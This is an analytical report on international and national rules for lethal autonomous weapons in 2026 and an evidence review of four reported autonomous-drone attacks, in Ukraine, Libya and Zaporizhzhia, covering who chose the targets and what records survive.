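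There is no sign that the Pentagon replaced the January 2023 text during 2026. Gerald Mako, writing in Small Wars Journal in August, called the 2023 revision the latest. He wrote that it refined the definitions and strengthened testing and review, but left unclear what "appropriate" judgement means when the enemy is jamming communications. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions rather than rewriting them. These are proposals, so a reviewer should still apply the 2023 wording.

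The directive governs the American armed forces, so it does not bind a Ukrainian unit that flies an American-made Hornet. Whether the Hornet would satisfy the directive does not directly affect whether a Ukrainian attack was lawful.

### The Geneva text before and after September 2026

The report that governments adopted in Geneva on 4 September 2026, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, is not a treaty and is not legally binding. It differs from the drafts that people often quote. The best-known draft, dated 18 December 2025, was explicitly provisional, and no part of it had consensus until the whole text did. Austria, which complained about deleted paragraphs, also called the report's level of ambition "quite below our expectations", according to the United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting for the Review Conference.

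| Subject | December 2025 draft, never agreed as a whole | Later changes and statements |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "control and human judgement" by September |
| Preset limits | target types, duration, area and number of attacks; a defined perimeter; military objects only | restriction to targets that are military by nature gone by July |
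| Stopping the weapon | timely deactivation, or self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation, or both | absent from the chair's summary of the adopted report |
| Understanding the weapon | effects that users can adequately anticipate and control | "explainable" gone on 3 September; "predictable", "reliable" and "traceable" still there that day |
| Making and transferring unlawful LAWS | states to refrain, with narrow exceptions | deleted by 3 September |
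| Investigation | effective internal mechanisms for incidents that may break the law of war | the chair's summary mentions responsibility and accountability, but not investigation |

In his summary, In den Bosch said the adopted report required control and human judgement, specified how people exercise them, and contained "relevant measures". He did not list the measures, so an item missing from his summary may still be in the report. The adopted document, not the December draft, is the source for the exact wording on limits, deactivation and investigation. Paragraph numbers can't be used to match passages between versions because they changed as the chair removed and moved text.

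According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the group had already agreed in its 2023 report that states should limit target types, duration and scope, and must train operators adequately. That report is not binding either, but a government that objects to such limits today would be objecting to something it accepted in 2023.

Even the December draft would not have required a live link. Its clause on stopping the weapon joined its two halves with "and/or", so a drone that disarmed itself after ten minutes could have complied without receiving a command. Such a timer protects only people who arrive after the ten minutes are up, whereas an operator with a working link might also spare those who arrive after two.

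Some participants worried that two late changes could weaken the duty to keep people in control. In the text of 3 September, the chair added the words "as feasible" to the paragraph on exercising human judgement. Sri Lanka warned that this could turn a legal duty into an operational preference and excuse unmonitored attacks in intense fighting. The campaign Stop Killer Robots feared that governments could now treat the list of control measures as optional. Their concern is understandable, since anyone claiming that control was not feasible would cite jamming first. But Article 57 already uses "feasible" for the duty to verify targets, and the word has never meant merely "convenient" there. A lawyer should check whether and where "as feasible" appears in the adopted report.

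A speaker from Nottingham University objected on 3 September that the new draft had also dropped the word "human" before "control" and from the phrase on a responsible chain of command. Another United Nations transcript records that Greece also preferred the earlier wording but accepted "control and human judgement" because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. With that clarification, the new word order probably changes little, though separating control from judgement may help governments that want to count a drone's preset limits as control.

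Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concluded that the adopted report did not fully reflect the progress of the talks but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

### What Türkiye and Russia mean by control

Shortly before the report was adopted, Türkiye stated for the record how it interprets several paragraphs, according to the United Nations transcript. It said that the terms "control" and "human judgment" set no legal standard beyond the existing law of war and do not require constant direct control. It also said that paragraph 36(d) does not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human authorised beforehand, "including for self-protection and navigation".

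On this reading, a commander who loads an area, a time limit and a target class has exercised control, even if the link is lost. Navigation and self-protection are fairly uncontroversial examples, but the word "including" leaves room for others, possibly target selection. Nobody responded when the chair asked whether anyone else wished to speak, but this is weak evidence of agreement because delegations were about to return to unfinished paragraphs that evening. Türkiye's statement shows how Türkiye will interpret the report and does not bind anyone else.

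Russia goes further in leaving the matter to each government. At the preparatory meeting it called human control an important element in complying with the law of war, but said that states should decide its forms and methods. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions and claimed that lethal autonomous weapons could reduce harm. A state that sets its own definition of control can hardly fail to meet it, so an investigator would learn little from a Russian assurance that a drone was under human control. Russia also accepted that the law of war fully applies to these weapons. This is more useful because an attack on civilians remains unlawful however Russia describes the control.

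### The Red Cross position

The ICRC wanted governments to use the July draft as the basis for a treaty, with two additions. Its working paper of August 2026 proposed a ban on LAWS that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The first part closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning such mines. The second part is aimed at recognition software and would make a drone that searches for the class "person" unlawful, however small its search area.

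The ICRC finds it hard to imagine such weapons being used in realistic combat without seriously endangering civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces, criminals and armed groups would acquire them. Its proposal would not stop a pilot from locking an FPV drone onto a particular soldier, because a person has chosen the target and the attack therefore falls outside the description of LAWS.

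The other addition would restrict LAWS to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, location or purpose, and can lose that status. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to civilian service before the strike. An operator with live video might notice that the soldiers have gone, but a drone loaded with a description of the bus would attack it anyway. The December draft limited LAWS to "military objects", which the ICRC treats as an earlier version of this restriction, but the July draft no longer included that limit.

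The restriction would make these drones considerably less useful to armies. Ukraine directs much of its mid-range campaign at logistics vehicles, and many military trucks look like civilian ones. A drone could still attack such a truck if an operator had picked it out, but could not search for trucks by itself. That limit may be justified in areas where civilians drive, but governments fighting wars that depend on attacking supply lines are unlikely to accept it soon.

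The ICRC also wanted to keep the draft's requirement for realistic testing and its ban on using LAWS whose effects users can't anticipate and limit. Neither provision requires a live link, so a drone that searches for tanks within tight limits could satisfy both without anyone watching, though the attacker would still have to meet the duties in Article 57.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

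On 21 November 2026 the Seventh Review Conference of the weapons convention ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to the legal news site Jurist, governments instead gave the group of experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. They left the choice between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until the drafting is complete.

Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed a binding protocol, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating one. But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted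 that governments had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

Governments have agreed for the first time to draft an instrument, rather than just elements of one, but they have not promised that it will bind them. Even if they adopt a protocol in 2028, it will enter into force only six months after 20 states have accepted it, and it will bind only the states that accept it. Commanders and investigators will probably have to work with existing law and national policy for several more years.

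### Ukraine's rule and the reports of change

Ukraine has a national rule on human decisions, but published accounts differ on whether it requires people to verify targets in the final stage of interception or bans AI from that stage. Mako, writing in Small Wars Journal, says it bans AI from that stage. He adds that Ukraine officially fields no systems that can select and engage targets without human involvement, and that it has supported United Nations resolutions on the role of humans in the use of force.

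The difference between a ban and a duty to verify matters a great deal for a drone that loses its link. A ban would outlaw terminal guidance, but a duty to verify could allow it if "final stage" includes the moment when the pilot locks onto the target, perhaps 20 seconds before impact. The duty would not allow a Hornet to choose a truck within a grid unless somebody checked the truck before the dive, and the defence ministry's description of those attacks does not mention such a check.

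The report that Ukraine may loosen the rule comes from a drone maker, and drone makers would gain from a looser rule, so it is weak evidence on its own. The tests of target-selecting systems in Crimea, which Fedorov announced, are stronger evidence. But a government can test a weapon before authorising it for general use, and there is no public confirmation that the rule has changed. An investigator needs the version of the rule that was in force on the day of the attack.

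In Geneva on 3 September, Ukraine supported the chair's text and proposed no substantive amendments. It said only that it understood the principles of the law of war to include humanity and military necessity. Articles 36 and 57 will continue to apply whatever Kyiv does with its own rule, because they are part of a treaty that a ministry cannot relax.

### Which rules need a live link

No binding international rule covered here requires a working link throughout an attack. Article 57 applies when a link exists and someone learns something that makes the attack unlawful. Ukraine's reported rule comes closest to requiring a link, but only under some interpretations.

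| Rule or proposal | Legal force | Does it demand a live link? | Does it accept preset limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 57 | Binds parties to the Protocol; similar duties exist in customary law | No, but those who can cancel an attack must do so when it becomes apparent that it is unlawful | Yes, if they and the other precautions make the attack lawful |
| Article 36 | Binds parties to the Protocol | No | Yes, as conditions of approval |
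| Directive 3000.09, operator selects the target | Binds American forces | No; the drone may finish that attack but not select a new target | Yes, for time and area |
| Directive 3000.09, software selects the target | Binds American forces | No | Yes, normally with senior approval |
| Geneva draft of December 2025 | None; later texts replaced it | No; self-neutralisation could replace a command | Yes, on targets, time, area and number of attacks |
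| Geneva report of September 2026 | Not binding | Not on Türkiye's reading of "control" | Yes on Türkiye's reading; check the adopted wording |
| ICRC additions | Proposal | No | Only for objects that are military by nature, never for people |
| Ukraine's rule, as a duty to verify | National policy, wording unclear | Until a person has verified the target | Not in place of that check |
| Ukraine's rule, as a ban on AI in the final stage | National policy, wording unclear | In effect yes, for a drone that must steer onto its target | No |

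## Applying the checks to reported cases

How the law of war and national policies apply to an attack depends on facts such as whether a person chose the target and whether anyone could still call off the drone. Public reports seldom contain all of these facts. The best-known reports of drones choosing their own targets come from a test in eastern Ukraine, the civil war in Libya and a Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia. Ukraine's everyday use of AI-guided drones is a useful comparison because journalists sometimes describe it in the same words. In each case, an investigator can ask who chose the target, what a person could see and cancel, which limits applied, what record survives and how good the evidence is.

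### The test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar

The original article, *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*, appeared in New Scientist on 10 June 2026, according to the Oxford Internet Institute (2026). One of the institute's professors commented on the test. The article's account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker who spoke to the magazine at a press event hosted by Ukraine's embassy in London.

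SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026) summarises an account of an attack by ten quadcopters. They flew 3 to 5 kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to a "Terminator mode" in which onboard software searched for targets and attacked them. Nobody had video or any other connection to the drones. Piloted drones inspected the area afterwards and found the dead.

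SOFX calls Kokhanovskyy the chief executive of the drone maker Aero Center, and dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians* calls him a co-owner. He could be both. His role in the test is less clear. Niles writes in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* that the aircraft were Kokhanovskyy's and that his company sent the piloted drones to check the result, while dev.ua reports that the Ukrainian military allegedly carried out the test. A supplier would know how the software worked but might have heard about the bodies from someone else.

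The reported number of deaths also changes between accounts. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Niles and a June note in Small Wars Journal give this as two soldiers, and dev.ua gives it as several. His words support a figure of about two, but not an exact count.

Nobody filmed the strikes, so the piloted drones could show only that there were bodies and a wrecked truck in the area. Near a front line, artillery or another unit's drone could have caused both. A picture of the same ground taken just before launch would largely settle this, but none is public. It is also unclear what happened to most of the attack drones. If each could strike only once, the two soldiers and the truck were at most three separate targets, so at least seven drones missed, crashed,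 found nothing or hit something that another drone had already hit.

Even the date of the test is uncertain. Small Wars Journal puts it around mid-2024, which fits "two years ago". SOFX adds that it took place during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, but Ukraine's main counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in the summer of 2023, and by mid-2024 Russian forces were attacking Chasiv Yar. Kokhanovskyy may have meant a smaller local operation. An investigator would need the exact date to find the right mission file and establish which rules applied at the time, since SOFX describes only Ukraine's current ban.

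If the account is accurate, the software chose the targets, and nobody could see or cancel the attacks once the search began. It is harder to tell whether anyone could have stopped the drones during the ten-minute approach. Kokhanovskyy said there was "no connection to the drone at all", but Gerald Mako writes in Small Wars Journal that the drones cut their link before they searched. If the link worked until then, somebody could have recalled the drones on the way. Otherwise, the last chance to stop them was at launch, and any picture of the area from that moment was ten minutes old when the search started.

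Kokhanovskyy mentioned only two limits, the number of drones and "this particular area", whose size he did not give. He said that the drones would kill everything they saw there, but the software presumably looked for people and vehicles, because without target classes it would also attack trees. None of these accounts mentions a check for civilians or for soldiers who were wounded or surrendering.

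Kokhanovskyy has a stake in people believing his account. He told New Scientist that he would love to work without Ukraine's restriction on autonomous attacks, and, according to the June note in Small Wars Journal, he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors. But he also said that the test was never repeated, which someone promoting the technology would be unlikely to invent. Ukraine's defence ministry did not comment.

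More than a dozen developers, drone makers and other specialists told Euromaidan Press that no weapon yet combined navigation, detection, target selection and attack without a pilot (*Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*). This counts somewhat against Kokhanovskyy's account, but the specialists may not have known about a single secret test. One of them, a drone developer who uses the name Walrus, said that both armies already had the capability but did not use it widely.

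It is therefore quite believable that somebody tried such drones, but the only evidence that they killed anyone is one man's description of what other drones found later. Articles repeating his account have made the evidence look stronger than it is, because he is still the only witness. SOFX writes that unnamed "investigators" held the drones responsible. OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, calls the test the "first confirmed instance" of AI systems killing people in combat, although Kyiv has confirmed nothing.

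### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Libyan case has a much more authoritative source, a report by a United Nations panel of experts, but the report does not describe any particular attack. In March 2020 the forces of Libya's UN-backed government began an offensive against those of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander, and the panel reported on the fighting a year later. Rešlová's case study in the ICRC's online casebook, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reproduces the paragraphs of the report that led to headlines about killer robots.

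In paragraph 63, the panel wrote that combat drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with further loitering munitions, hunted down Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" between operator and munition.

The first sentence lists several kinds of weapon, including ordinary remotely piloted aircraft, and joins them with "or", so it does not establish which of them hit anything. The second sentence describes only what the programming allowed. A drone that does not need a data link may still have one, and a person may have been using that link to choose the target.

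The panel mentioned casualties in the next paragraph of its report, but they may not have been people. It wrote that drones and autonomous weapons together were highly effective against Haftar's Pantsir S-1 air-defence systems, and the following sentence begins "These suffered significant casualties, even when used in a passive electro-optical role". "These" most naturally refers to the Pantsirs, since only equipment has an electro-optical role. An article in The Verge, which Rešlová also reproduces, took it to mean Haftar's forces. Crews may well have died in the Pantsirs, but the panel did not say so, and it did not say that Kargu-2s had hit the Pantsirs.

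The panel's task helps to explain why it did not report whether an operator was watching when a particular Kargu-2 struck. It monitored the arms embargo on Libya, so it had to identify the weapons that foreign governments had supplied. The operator's role hardly mattered for that purpose, although a court or accident investigator would need to know it.

To conclude that a Kargu-2 killed someone autonomously, a reader has to accept that one took part in an attack, that it was in its autonomous mode, that it hit its target and that a person died as a result. Somebody who thought each step 70 per cent likely, given the ones before it, should put the whole chain at only

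0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24

These percentages are invented, but a story can be plausible at every step and still probably be false.

Specialists disagreed about how much to read into the panel's wording. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, told The Verge that the wording "heavily implies" the use of machine learning in the attack. The manufacturer, STM, had advertised learning algorithms that could deal with moving targets, including people. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, accepted that soldiers could use the Kargu-2 autonomously but said we don't necessarily know that they did. He added that long-range missiles and howitzers were used in the same battle, which makes it hard to attribute any death to one system. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) likewise notes that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons killed anyone.

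McDonald's caution is better justified. Kallenborn himself explained why inspecting the weapon would not show whether it had attacked autonomously: "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually." Working memory recovered from the wreckage or the operator's ground station might reveal the mode, but neither is public. The panel's report is good evidence that a weapon capable of attacking without a link reached Libya, but it does not show, for any individual attack, what the operator could see, whether the operator could cancel it, or what limits applied.

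### Ukrainian attacks "without an operator"

In October 2026 Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, published an article about AI at the front with a headline that translates as "Found it, hit it. Now without an operator." The headline is ambiguous. A reader could easily take it to mean that Ukrainian drones now choose whom to kill, but a soldier might also say "without an operator" about a drone that steers itself onto a truck its pilot has picked.

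Below its headline, Radio Svoboda printed a remark about software that draws a square around a target from a kilometre away. This case fits neither description exactly, because the software finds the object first but a person still has a picture that shows the square. Human oversight depends on whether the drone then waits for that person's approval.

Reports may use the same phrase for three kinds of attack. The pilot may find a truck and lock the drone onto it, the software may find the truck and the pilot accept it as the target, or the software may find the truck and attack it without anyone's approval. The first two can leave identical final seconds of video, in which a square around a truck grows until the picture cuts out. To tell them apart, an investigator would need the earlier part of the recording and a timed log of the pilot's commands. If the square appeared before the pilot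 had turned the camera towards the truck, the software probably found the truck. If the log contains no command to confirm the target, the software may also have chosen the target.

An attack that the pilot Mex described to Reuters seems to belong to the first kind. According to The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, Mex, who flies in the Kharkiv region, said he had struck what appeared to be a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away, and that the hit would probably have been impossible without AI-assisted targeting. A person evidently knew what he was attacking, although pilots can also misidentify targets, and this one was only described as "what appeared to be" a tank.

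Mex could have cancelled the attack until he lost the uplink. Over smooth ground, a drone 20 kilometres from an antenna 5 metres high stays above the radio horizon until it descends to about 7 metres. He might therefore have kept the uplink almost until impact if there were no hills or jamming, but jamming around the tank could have cut it while the drone was still hundreds of metres away. The strike's success doesn't show which happened.

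Other Ukrainian drones rely more on decisions made before launch. InternetUA, summarising a Financial Times report from September 2026, writes that drones can recognise dozens of categories of military object, and that the operator sets the parameters before launch and the system then helps to detect and classify targets. It is unclear from the word "helps" whether a person approves the result. The Hornet, which looks for targets within a grid, comes closer to attacking independently, unless its operators normally confirm the target first.

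According to the summary, the time between finding a target and attacking it has fallen from about 20 minutes early in the war to under two minutes for some stages, and sometimes to seconds. An operator can give real approval in a few seconds only if they were already following the target.

Ukraine has no single practice. Its forces use more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision, and the government's online marketplace offers units 46 AI products, from target recognition to automatic terminal guidance, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*. CSIS found in early 2025 that Ukrainian systems typically did not find, select and engage targets entirely by themselves. That finding is a helpful baseline, but it is weak evidence of what any particular system does by itself in late 2026.

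Official totals don't separate the kinds of attack either. Ukraine says that strikes using AI increased tenfold in 2026, according to InternetUA. That total could include both strikes in which a tracker holds a pilot's lock for the last 200 metres and strikes in which a program picks out a truck by itself. The rise could therefore consist almost entirely of attacks in which a person chose the target.

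Limits and records also vary with the system and the unit. Soldiers' accounts are good evidence of how crews use the software, but they can't show who chose the target in an attack the soldiers haven't described.

### The wreckage from Zaporizhzhia

A Molniya drone killed three people in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The New York Times report behind most later accounts, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), describes what Ukrainian investigators found in the debris of this and other attacks on the city.

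The drones had cameras but no antennas, and none of the group of about six was transmitting. Radio silence alone does not rule out an uplink, because a drone can receive commands without transmitting, but the missing antennas make one less likely. Antennas can break off in a crash, but damage is unlikely to explain every missing antenna, since some of the drones failed to explode and stayed largely intact. The radio silence is also some evidence that the drones flew without antennas.

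A fibre-optic drone would also emit no radio signal and need no antenna. Meduza's list of the investigators' reasons does not include a check for a cable or spool. But the contents of the onboard computer make this explanation unlikely. According to Ukrainian officials, the drone that killed the three people carried a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer. Its unencrypted memory held terrain images that the drone could compare with its camera view to stay on course. A pilot steering over a cable would have little use for these images.

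The terrain images show that the drone could navigate by itself, but they don't show that it chose a target. Many long-range drones have flown to fixed coordinates without an operator for years. The evidence of target selection is the code, which officials said revealed the kinds of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack, such as propane tanks. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the drone a preprogrammed tool that had been trained in virtual reality to track specific objects.

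According to the investigators, the software was meant to pick the drone's exact aim point at the petrol station. But Kramer writes that the drone hit a wall on the way there and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. The software therefore did not select the people who died, and nobody knows whether it had selected a tank before the crash.

This affects who should be held responsible for the deaths. Somebody decided to send an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city, and a drone guided only by coordinates could have killed the same people by hitting the same wall. Local air defence officials say that Russia aimed its test drones at petrol station pumps and tanks and at military recruitment centres. Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) reports that Beskrestnov told a Ukrainian technology site that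 Russia had also used AI-driven V2U drones against petrol stations in Kharkiv in May. Attacks on petrol stations in two cities, with two models of drone, look much more like a human choice than a recognition error. An investigator should ask who approved the attacks before asking why the software steered as it did.

If the drone was designed without antennas, nobody could see or cancel the attack. The known limits on the drone were the destination, the stored route and the types of object in its code. There is no public information about a time limit or what the drone would have done if it had found no tank.

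Ukraine, a party to the war, has handled the physical evidence. Officials showed reporters two drones that had not destroyed themselves. The reporters photographed the computer inside each, and Nvidia confirmed from the pictures that it was a Jetson Orin. This outside check covers only the hardware in those two drones. Nobody outside Ukraine is known to have examined the code, and, as Meduza points out, the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article.

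The forensic team examined debris from the fatal strike, and Ukraine had already found similar drones before 6 July, so it is reasonable to infer that the fatal one was built the same way. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the Nvidia module the best proof that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The module is good proof of an experiment, but the same computer could also run a tracker that only follows a target chosen by an operator. The missing antennas and the code are therefore better evidence of who controlled this attack.

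### The four cases side by side

| Question | Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar test | Kargu-2 in Libya | Ukrainian AI-assisted attacks | Zaporizhzhia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the target? | The software, by Kokhanovskyy's account | Unknown | A pilot in many attacks, perhaps the software in others | People chose the petrol station; the software was to choose the aim point |
| What could a person see? | Nothing during the search | Unknown | The target, until the downlink failed, if a pilot locked on; possibly only the search area otherwise | Almost certainly nothing |
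| What could a person cancel? | Nothing during the search; unclear on the way there | Unknown | The attack, while the uplink worked and the drone accepted an abort | Almost certainly nothing |
| Which limits applied? | An area of unknown size and a group of ten drones | Unknown | Depends on the system and the mission | A destination, a stored route and certain types of object |
| What record survives? | No film of the strikes; perhaps film of the aftermath | None in public | Ground recordings, where units keep them | Debris, terrain images and code, held by Ukraine |
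| How good is the evidence? | One witness with an interest in the technology | Good on what the weapon could do, poor on what it did | Good on how crews work, poor on any single attack | Strong that nobody was steering, weaker on what the software did |

Reports most often omit what the software had detected when the drone attacked and which rule allowed the attack. This information is missing even in the Zaporizhzhia case, because a list of objects that the drone can recognise does not show which of them, if any, it had recognised before it hit the wall.

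Some of the missing evidence may still exist. For the test near Bakhmut, the mission file and the piloted drones' recordings would be most useful, and would at least establish the date, the area and the number of dead. In Libya, an operator's ground station might show whether a Kargu-2 had a link and whether a person chose its target. Ukrainian units could compare their recordings with the times when operators confirmed targets. The Zaporizhzhia evidence is the easiest to test further, since Ukraine could give an outside laboratory a copy of the computer's memory to check for a log of the last flight.
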